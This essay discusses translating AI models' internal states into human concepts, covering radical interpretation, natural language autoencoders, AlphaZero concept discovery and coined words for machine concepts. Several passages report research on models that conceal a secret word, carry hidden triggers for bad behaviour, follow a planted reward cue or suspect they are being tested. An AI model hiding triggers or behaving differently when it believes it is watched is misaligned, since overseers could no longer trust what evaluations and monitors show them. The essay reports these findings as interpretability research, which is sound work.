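Gareth Evans objected that words have to combine with other words. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, so if "gavagai" means "rabbit part", people should accept "white gavagai" when they see that foot. If they refuse, "rabbit" looks like the better translation. A defender of "rabbit part" could reply that the local word for "white" means "part of a white animal" when it is used with "gavagai". That would fit what people say, but it is a much less plausible account of how they understand new combinations of words.

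### Behaviour and what lies behind it

In Davidson's version of the problem, *radical interpretation*, an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs as well as the meanings of their words. The interpreter uses the principle of charity to do both, but has only behaviour as evidence. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens inside his head, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means.

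Lewis and Quine disagreed about whether this problem has a single answer. Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two quite different answers perfectly satisfied all the known constraints, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of faith than an argument. But Quine's examples don't refute it, because in them he tests the rival translation manuals mainly against what speakers say.

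Nobody has ever had that much information about a person, but researchers can have nearly all of it about a neural network. They can read every weight and activation, rerun the network on any input, and change one number to see what happens. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that they use this access to interpret machines the way Lewis wanted to interpret Karl.

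Chalmers argues that we need to find a system's *propositional attitudes* as well as its concepts. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Believing a proposition, wanting it to be true, and giving it some probability are all propositional attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, we need to know whether it believes that the war has started or has the war as a goal. For people who doubt that machines have minds, Chalmers suggests looser versions of these attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

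Chalmers's long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning and assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square. Chalmers allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that our language cannot express. The log would then need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly.

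To decide what to write in the log, researchers can look at what normally activates an internal pattern (its *information*) and what the pattern makes the system do (its *use*). One group of researchers did both with a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained probes to identify the colour of the piece on each square from the network's activations. Then they changed an activation so that the probe detected a white piece where there had been a black one, and the network's moves suited the altered board.

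A researcher who can inspect a model's internals has much more evidence than Quine's linguist. If a translation manual has to translate "white" as "part of a white animal" in some combinations, she can look for a step in the network that makes this adjustment. If there isn't one, the manual describes how the network works poorly, even if it fits everything the network writes.

But the internals may not settle every question. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, so no pattern can carry information about one without the other. The way the model uses a pattern may separate them, though Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave many cases undecided. To recognise a step that deals with parts, the researcher must also have already interpreted some other activations as being about parts. The linguist has a similar problem with "the same as". And on many theories,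 what a state refers to depends on the world around it. In an example by Hilary Putnam, people on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Two identical networks, one on each planet, might refer to different liquids.

Quine would say that weights and activations are only more physical facts, which can't settle which translation is correct. He may be right that nothing settles whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit parts", but we seem to understand other people well enough despite that uncertainty. It matters more to rule out mistranslations that would change how we expect the model to behave, such as mistaking a goal for a belief, and access to the internals can help a great deal with that.

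### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed an early test of translation in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They studied artificial agents that learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two agents had to drive cars to their destinations without colliding, although each could see only its own position. In others, one agent had to tell another which of two colours or two pictures of birds was the right one. The agents invented their own messages, so they shared no vocabulary with people.

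The researchers proposed that a message and an English sentence mean the same if they would give a listener the same beliefs about what the speaker can see. They measured the difference between the two sets of beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sullivan and Koller also used for language drift, and averaged it over situations. The best translation of a message is the sentence with the lowest average divergence.

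For example, suppose a car's message makes the listener 90% sure that the other car is to the north rather than the south. Suppose also that "I'm in the north" would make the listener 85% sure, while "I'm coming" would leave the chances even. The divergences are

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.01

for "I'm in the north", and

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

for "I'm coming", so "I'm in the north" is the better translation.

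It would be simpler to translate the agent's message as whatever people usually say in the situations where the agent sends it, but this could lose the useful part of the message, because people may say "I'm coming" everywhere out of habit. Andreas and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, players who communicate through translations that match their beliefs do not do much worse than players who share a language.

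This method could in principle reveal a message that English cannot express, because even the best sentence would have a high divergence. But researchers have to decide in advance which facts the beliefs are about, such as where the cars are. If a message also conveyed something they had not thought of, the comparison would miss it. A listener's beliefs about positions are a very small part of the information a modern language model processes.

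### Into English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need a list of facts. It uses two modified copies of the language model they want to understand. One copy, the *describer*, receives an activation and writes a few short passages of English about it. The other, the *rebuilder*, receives only those passages and tries to reproduce the original activation.

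If *h* is the original activation, *V* the describer and *R* the rebuilder, training tries to lower

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but someone then has to label its features, whereas here the description is already in English.

Training has two stages. The first is needed because an untrained describer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages of text and writes guesses about what a language model might be thinking about at the point where each passage stops. The describer learns to produce these guesses from the activations at those points, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

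In the second stage, which uses no guesses, the describer writes descriptions of an activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the ones that let the rebuilder reproduce the activation most closely. Meanwhile, the rebuilder learns to reproduce the activation more closely from whatever the describer writes. A penalty discourages the describer from moving too far from its earlier style. Some early runs that skipped the first stage produced garbled text even as the rebuilt activations improved.

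Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.50 and the rebuilder's average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A rebuilder that ignored the descriptions and always gave the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Because FVE uses squared distances, a score of 0.7 can make the rebuilt states seem closer to the originals than they are. The typical error is √0.15 ≈ 0.39, which is 55% of the typical distance from the mean, √0.50 ≈ 0.71.

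After the first stage, the score was usually 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, it was 0.6 to 0.8 for the three Claude models the researchers studied. A few hundred words of English can therefore carry much of what distinguishes one activation from another.

### Do the words have their ordinary meanings?

The describer and the rebuilder train together, so they could develop a private code. They might use "lack" to mean "brief", as Gemma did when researchers asked it for synonyms of its new word. To look for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their passages, and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. A code that depended on particular English words would probably not survive translation into French. Compressing the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much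 more, but compression also removes information.

The French test cannot rule out every unusual meaning. If the model's "rabbit" meant an undetached rabbit part, a translator would still write "lapin", and the rebuilder could give "lapin" that same meaning. Paraphrasing can only show that the rebuilder doesn't depend on the exact wording.

Editing a description gives evidence about whether the model uses the information described. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked to complete the couplet. Descriptions of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and Claude usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference between the two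 to Claude's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

Adding "mouse" to the description might have made the word more likely even if Claude had no plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number for Claude to copy, so the description had identified something that affects Claude's choice.

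We still don't know which attitude Claude has here. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output. All of these might respond to the edit in the same way, but they would be different entries in Chalmers's thought log.

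### Frequent false details

The descriptions often contain false details. When Claude read the line about the carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Most of the mistakes were still related to the text, such as naming the wrong historical source for a passage about Korean history.

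In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rebuilt activations improved during training, but the share of false claims in the descriptions stayed about the same. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not reliably enough to show which individual claims were true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often right. The paper therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

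This worked well when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude began to write it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on the descriptions.

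### Recognising a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can get a high reconstruction score and still be wrong about what the model is doing, because the score depends on whether the description lets the rebuilder find the right activation. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The rebuilder may need only the first claim, so the second could be false without lowering the score.

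Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions matched the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations better.

Šekrst and Geld prefer tests that change the model's internal state and check a prediction about what the model will do. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This probably would not have happened if the original feature had represented something other than Texas.

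Intervening is harder when two descriptions predict nearly the same thing. Anthropic used the method to find out whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, and reports that descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known programming test but on fewer than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to look more natural also tended to make such descriptions rarer. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might track only how artificial a prompt looks. This resembles the choice between rabbits and rabbit parts, except that tests and artificial prompts can occur separately. To tell them apart, researchers could use a natural-looking prompt in which Claude finds a note saying that the conversation is a test, and an artificial-looking prompt from a real user.

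### High scores from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the score depends little on truth. The researchers trained describers for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Claude, and changed the guesses used in the first stage. When every guess ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, reinforcement learning soon removed the sentence, presumably because it took up space and didn't help rebuild activations.

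Then they had Claude write deliberately false guesses related to each text. After the first stage, the score was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 when the guesses were sincere. By the end of training it had risen to 0.68, almost as high as the ordinary version's 0.70. Yet a judge (another Claude model) rated only 0.7% of the claims as true. It rated 7.6% of the ordinary version's claims as true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

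One possible explanation is that the rebuilder relies mostly on a few true details. Even when Claude tried to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A version trained only on the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, scored 0.67. The false claims could also vary with the text in ways that the rebuilder learns to use, much as lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls.

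Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. For a publicly released Qwen describer, only about 2% of specific claims made a detectable difference to the result. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed many claims that should have mattered. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto hid the content words, so the general subject of a description seems to matter more than its details.

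Dingeto also found private codes in a small artificial setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the rebuilder learned to rely on some words that were false. A second rebuilder, which had never trained with the describer, still used the true claims but mostly could not use the coded words. Testing descriptions on a separately trained rebuilder is a useful check for larger models too, because a rebuilder trained with the describer may share its mistakes.

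### What is in the missing 20 to 40%?

The final score is 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. Several ordinary explanations could account for this remainder without any concepts that English lacks.

Some of the unexplained part may be noise that has no effect on what the model does. Some may be fine detail, such as the exact wording of an earlier page, which English can express but not in a description of fewer than 500 tokens. Some is probably due to too little training. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount, so longer training might have explained more.

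Dingeto found direct evidence that describers omit familiar things. In one artificial setting, probes could recover certain ordinary facts from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but those facts appeared correctly in the describer's output only 15% to 26% of the time, even though the template had words for them.

The score also gives little idea of how many concepts are missing. Suppose a model has a concept that English lacks, which is active in one activation out of every thousand and accounts for a fifth of the variance when it is. If the descriptions always left it out, the score would fall by only

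0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

English might therefore be unable to express some of a model's concepts even if the score is 0.999, and it might be able to express all of them if the score is only 0.6, because the remaining 0.4 could be noise.

A concept that English lacks could also be in the part that the descriptions do explain. The describer might convey it with a private code, or by mentioning several texts where it occurs. The rebuilder could then recover the activation, but a human reader would see only an odd list of topics.

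Researchers could start looking for what a translation misses by comparing each activation with its rebuilt version. If removing the difference doesn't change what the model writes, it is probably noise. If the difference shrinks with longer descriptions or further training, it probably came from missing detail or weak training. A difference that affects the model's answers, recurs in many texts and persists despite longer descriptions and further training would be a much better candidate for a new concept.

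Describers may be able to help with this. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models finetuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and gave the difference to a describer. For most of these models, the description revealed the word. Researchers could try the same with the part the rebuilder misses, though a describer that has already left something out may leave it out again.

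### What a model can't put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in an activation is "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models can put only some of their internal states into words. It uses the directions that Murphy and Brostow compared across models. Each direction makes a model more likely to produce a certain word. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features lie outside the set the directions form. When the researchers suppressed that set, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.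 The method works best for concepts that correspond to a single token, so some of what it leaves out may have names that are several words long.

People may find it easy to describe internal states that a model can't put into words, such as the curve that Claude uses to count characters in a line. Conversely, a model might produce a description that people can't understand.

In the newest experiments, descriptions of a model's activations sometimes revealed information that the model had but could not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every way of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did better than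 Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model may have less information of this kind.

Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method by giving the describer activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, where some information is easier to find. They then made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this scoring throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

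With longer training, descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved maths problems and about the period of a book, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the describer replaces useful information with whatever does more to rebuild the activation. A concept that people would want to know about could therefore disappear from the descriptions even though the model still had it and English had words for it.

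These experiments check descriptions against facts that people already know, such as the writer's native language. Researchers have no such facts for a concept that nobody has. They could instead give people a description and ask them to predict, in cases they haven't seen, which texts will activate the state and how altering it will change the model's behaviour. If the predictions are accurate, and more accurate than those made without the description, they are good evidence for the translation, even if no existing word matches the concept.

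## Can people be taught a machine's concepts?

In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game, which it also won, surprised Lee and the commentators. People still discuss the move as a case where a machine found something that people had missed.

Anyone can copy move 37 by putting a stone in the same place, but to learn a concept from it, a player would have to know in which other positions a similar move works, and they can't learn that from a single move. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern on the board that people had never thought of, and say that nobody has yet understood it. But AlphaGo also looks ahead through many possible continuations, so it may have found the move by calculation, without recognising a new pattern.

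### Searching AlphaZero for concepts

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that it still learned many human chess concepts. A search for new concepts therefore has to exclude the familiar ones. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this and then teach the new concepts to people.

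AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows those moves through many continuations. It then chooses the line of play it rates highest. If the pieces become more active along that line than along the lower-rated ones, for example, piece activity may be the reason for the choice.

Schut and colleagues look for such reasons without deciding beforehand what they might be. They search for a direction *v* in the activations that scores the best line at least as high as a worse one at every step:

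*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the best line and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation after *t* moves of the worse one. To calculate *v* · *z*, you multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results. Suppose the activations at some step are (2, 1, 5) on the best line and (1, 1, 6) on the worse one. Then *v* = (1, 0, 0) passes the test, because *v* · *z* is 2 on the best line and 1 on the worse one. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

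Many directions usually satisfy the inequality, so the researchers choose the one with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, which tends to leave most of its numbers at zero. A list containing only zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so they require the best line to score higher by some margin. They also compare the best line with several worse ones that branch off at different points, which makes a direction less likely to fit by accident.

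The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 points stronger on Elo, the scale used to rate chess players, so the search focused on what AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

Schut and colleagues decided where in the network to look by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games and counting how many independent directions the activations filled. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games filled 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857, about 5% fewer. AlphaZero's positions were not themselves more varied, since the board descriptions given to the network filled 728 directions for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack, but the measure is crude because a direction need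 not be a concept.

### Two filters

Most of the directions found in this way are useless, because they stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only those they could teach to another network. For each direction, they collected other positions where it separated the best line from worse ones. For the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.

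In the reported examples, the student improved much more when it studied positions illustrating one concept than when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Brief training on a small set of positions taught it as much about the concept as AlphaZero had learned in 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from a limited number of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They calculated

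novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games),

and kept a direction only if the result was positive however many main directions they allowed. This removed another 27.1% of the candidates that were left. Since 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017, fewer than one in fifty survived both filters.

A high novelty score means that an idea fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but grandmasters may still understand the idea and avoid it because it is hard to carry out under time pressure. Schut and colleagues themselves note that people play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, including tiredness and lack of time, while AlphaZero is trained to find the best move.

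### Four grandmasters

All four participants were grandmasters who had held world championship titles. Each first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of puzzles, with four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name for any concept or any indication of which puzzles shared one.

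| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which matches 7 out of 16. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 right answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

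One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for one concept and two of the four new ones. In one of the first four, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero puts it on a more aggressive square, waits for Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the Black king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

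In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. Players normally keep such pawns to protect the king, and the grandmaster called the plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept linking the two puzzles is to use short-term tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but they admit that this may not capture it and that the link may not be clear. Chess players already have words for all the parts of this idea, such as "sacrifice" and "weakness". If a phrase picked out just the right positions, this would be an unnamed concept. If no phrase did, but players could still learn it from examples, it would be a learnable new concept. The study doesn't show which it is.

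### Why did the scores rise?

The grandmasters may have scored higher because they learned AlphaZero's concepts, but there are other explanations. They attempted different puzzles before and after the teaching. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, so neither set should have been harder on the whole. But with only four puzzles per concept, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points.

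Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. But for eight rises, three ties and two falls with that average, the standard error must be at least 0.3 if calculated in the usual way. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported figure suggests.

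The student networks learned less from random positions than from positions for a single concept, so their improvement didn't come just from watching a stronger player. The experiment on people apparently lacked this comparison, as the researchers describe no grandmasters who studied random positions. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may simply have become more suspicious of natural moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the improvement, but they think it less likely because grandmasters look for surprising moves all the time.

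The researchers could have used the same four grandmasters to test whether they had learned specific concepts or a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so each could also have tried some of the final puzzles for concepts that only another grandmaster had studied. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, they would have learned a general lesson. If they had improved mainly on the concepts they studied, it would be much more plausible that they had learned those concepts.

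Nobody improved on five of the concepts, but this is weak evidence that people cannot grasp them. The grandmasters had limited time, saw few examples and could not ask why AlphaZero had rejected their own moves. The study was also designed to find concepts that people could learn. Its first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples, so it probably discarded many that are harder to teach. Even if an ungraspable concept had passed both filters, the study could not have distinguished it from a few hard puzzles, which could also prevent improvement.

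Even so, starting from the machine's own choices, as Schut and colleagues did, is a better way to look for new concepts than testing for human ones. Their method produced positions that people could study. Lomasov and colleagues tested for human concepts in another chess network and found that these concepts fade in the later layers, but could not say what replaces them.

### Coining words for machine concepts

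The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but players also teach each other with words. A "fork" is a move that attacks two pieces at once, and without words like this, discussing chess would be very long-winded. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who want to understand AI will also have to coin words, for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want machines to use.

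A good new word should be general enough to be useful but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific, and a word like "thing" is too general. The concept it names should also be just beyond what people already understand. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. This is also a reason to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to world champions first.

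They think new words would also discourage people from seeing human concepts in machines where there are none. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single number inside a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. It became known as the "sentiment neuron". If the researchers had called it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, readers would have been less likely to assume that it matched their own idea of sentiment.

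One objection is that coining words will be unnecessary, because machines will come to share our concepts as they grow. Language models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and emails, so any remaining difference may disappear too. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a gap can close as machines catch up with people and open again once machines overtake them. They also expect adversarial examples to continue to exist and defeat human reasoning.

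The point about overtaking people is the better of the two, since people do seem to respond slightly to some adversarial images. But a machine can overtake people without having new concepts. Schut and colleagues mention three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with what people already know, and knowledge that people lack. They use "superhuman knowledge" for both the second and the third, so even what they found in AlphaZero might be a new way of using concepts people already have.

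Hewitt and colleagues also reply to the objection that existing words are enough by pointing out that short words combine easily. English speakers can make "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be much harder if they had to use a paragraph in place of "house" each time.

This is a good reason to coin words, but a new word is only as useful as people's understanding of what it stands for. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is not the same as understanding it. "Gloobish", Cappelen and Dever's word for whatever makes a machine's red light flash, is easy to introduce, but the word alone doesn't help anyone predict the next flash.

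### Teaching a model a new word

In their later experiments with Gemma, Hewitt and colleagues trained only the numbers that represent each new word, and then asked the model to explain the words. Each training example contained a question, a request for the new kind of answer, and an answer that fitted the intended concept. The seven concepts were long answers, short answers, single sentences, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers.

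To measure how well a word worked, they calculated how far it moved Gemma from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change. Most produced close to 100% or slightly more, but the word for long answers produced only 36%.

The researchers then asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, such as what answers of this kind are like. Although Gemma had never seen a definition of any of the words, it described the one for wrong answers as a word for incomplete or meaningless replies, "like a digital shrug". Gemini, the larger Google model, condensed Gemma's replies into an instruction. When the researchers used this instruction in place of the new word, it achieved 83% of the intended change on average.

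That figure is impressive, but it may partly reflect Gemini's own inferences. Gemma's replies to the questions could themselves show the behaviour Gemma was supposed to describe. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", where Gemini may have based its description on how often Gemma used the word rather than on Gemma's description of itself.

An instruction can also work without having the right meaning. The instruction for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. It achieved 127% of the intended change, more than the new word did, because the resulting answers were even worse than the examples. Someone who read it would expect gibberish, but the researchers had only meant to teach a word for "wrong". Similarly, a false description of an activation can still allow another model to rebuild that activation.

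Gemma was worse at giving synonyms. On average, the first synonym it gave produced 25% of the intended change, and the best one produced 39%. For the word that meant frequent use of "like", it gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The researchers had started that word with the numbers for "single", so the synonyms probably reflected that starting point rather than the meaning learned in training.

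### Lack

Some synonyms worked although people would never have chosen them. The first that the researchers noticed was "lack", Gemma's odd synonym for brevity. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the drop from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 was

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) ≈ 65%

of the intended change. When someone asked for a tiramisu recipe and a lack answer, Gemma's recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking Gemini for lack answers cut its median length from 37 sentences to 4.

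Hewitt and colleagues call words like this *machine-only synonyms*. In another example, Gemma gives a more flattering answer when asked for an "unrivaled" one. Google made both Gemma and Gemini, so the odd use of "lack" may come from something in their shared training, and other companies' models may not respond the same way.

"Lack" is machine-only in the sense that people don't expect it to mean "brief". Anyone who has seen the tiramisu recipe can use the word that way afterwards. A bigger obstacle is that people would not think to look for such a word, because it seems unrelated to the length of an answer. The researchers found it only because they asked the model and tested its answer.

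The experiments gave people and models a way to exchange concepts, but most were human concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Five further words, for instance, stood for themes such as islands and payments. The closest to a machine's own concept was "likely", which meant an answer that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

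"Likely" is an unnamed concept, since the last paragraph defined it in a few words. People would still find it hard to use, because they could hardly sort answers by Gemini's probabilities without running Gemini. In this experiment Gemma learned the concept, and nobody tested whether a person could.

To teach people something new this way, researchers would have to start with a distinction that a model already makes but nobody can describe. They could train a word on examples of it, ask the model what the word means, and see whether people who read the answer can sort new examples correctly. As one starting point, Hewitt and colleagues suggest the lists of numbers that can transmit a preference, such as one for owls, from one model to another.

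### Asking questions

A description is the same for every reader, but a good teacher finds out what a student has misunderstood and changes the explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people in this way. The model would take the initiative, keep track of what the person understands over a long conversation, and help them form a better picture of how it works.

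Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk and tutor chess players. If a player understood sacrifices but had trouble judging complicated positions, the tutor would identify this, introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that build up to it. The player could ask questions along the way. The grandmasters in the chess study had no interactive tutor like this. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would reply.

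The talking AlphaZero is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment on whether people learn more from such conversations. They expect this to be hard to test. Each student's replies change what the tutor does next, so no two lessons would be the same. Another language model could play the student in some of the tests, but that would not show that people can learn the concept.

It is also doubtful that a model can explain what it is doing. Claude described adding by carrying the one, but its activations showed a different method. A tutor with the same weakness might teach a clear, plausible concept that had little to do with its own play. AlphaZero doesn't produce language. If a separate language model explained its moves, that model would be like Davidson's Saturnians, translating into our language from one we can't check. In chess, at least, there is a good test. If players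 who had talked to the tutor could predict AlphaZero's moves in new positions better than players who had studied only its games, the explanations would have taught them something about AlphaZero.

Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is unsuitable for a model that deliberately deceives people, and that it may miss behaviour that a thorough examination of the network would find. They suggest combining conversation with examination of the network, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. Researchers could strengthen or remove part of a network while the model explains what is happening, and compare its explanation with the effect of the change.

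### Reading the machine's proofs

Mathematicians now have a lot of machine reasoning to learn from. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model worked mostly from a single prompt per problem. One manuscript proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude.

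Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with", although perhaps nobody had had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. That sounds like a new combination of known concepts. At first glance, Keating thought that the Riemann proof used something completely different. But a first glance doesn't establish that the proof contains a new concept, and its ideas could differ from those in the quasi-Riemann proof without being new to mathematics.

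The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* puts its length at 250,000 pages. Independent mathematicians have confirmed that the proof is correct, but it is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas that would be useful elsewhere, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

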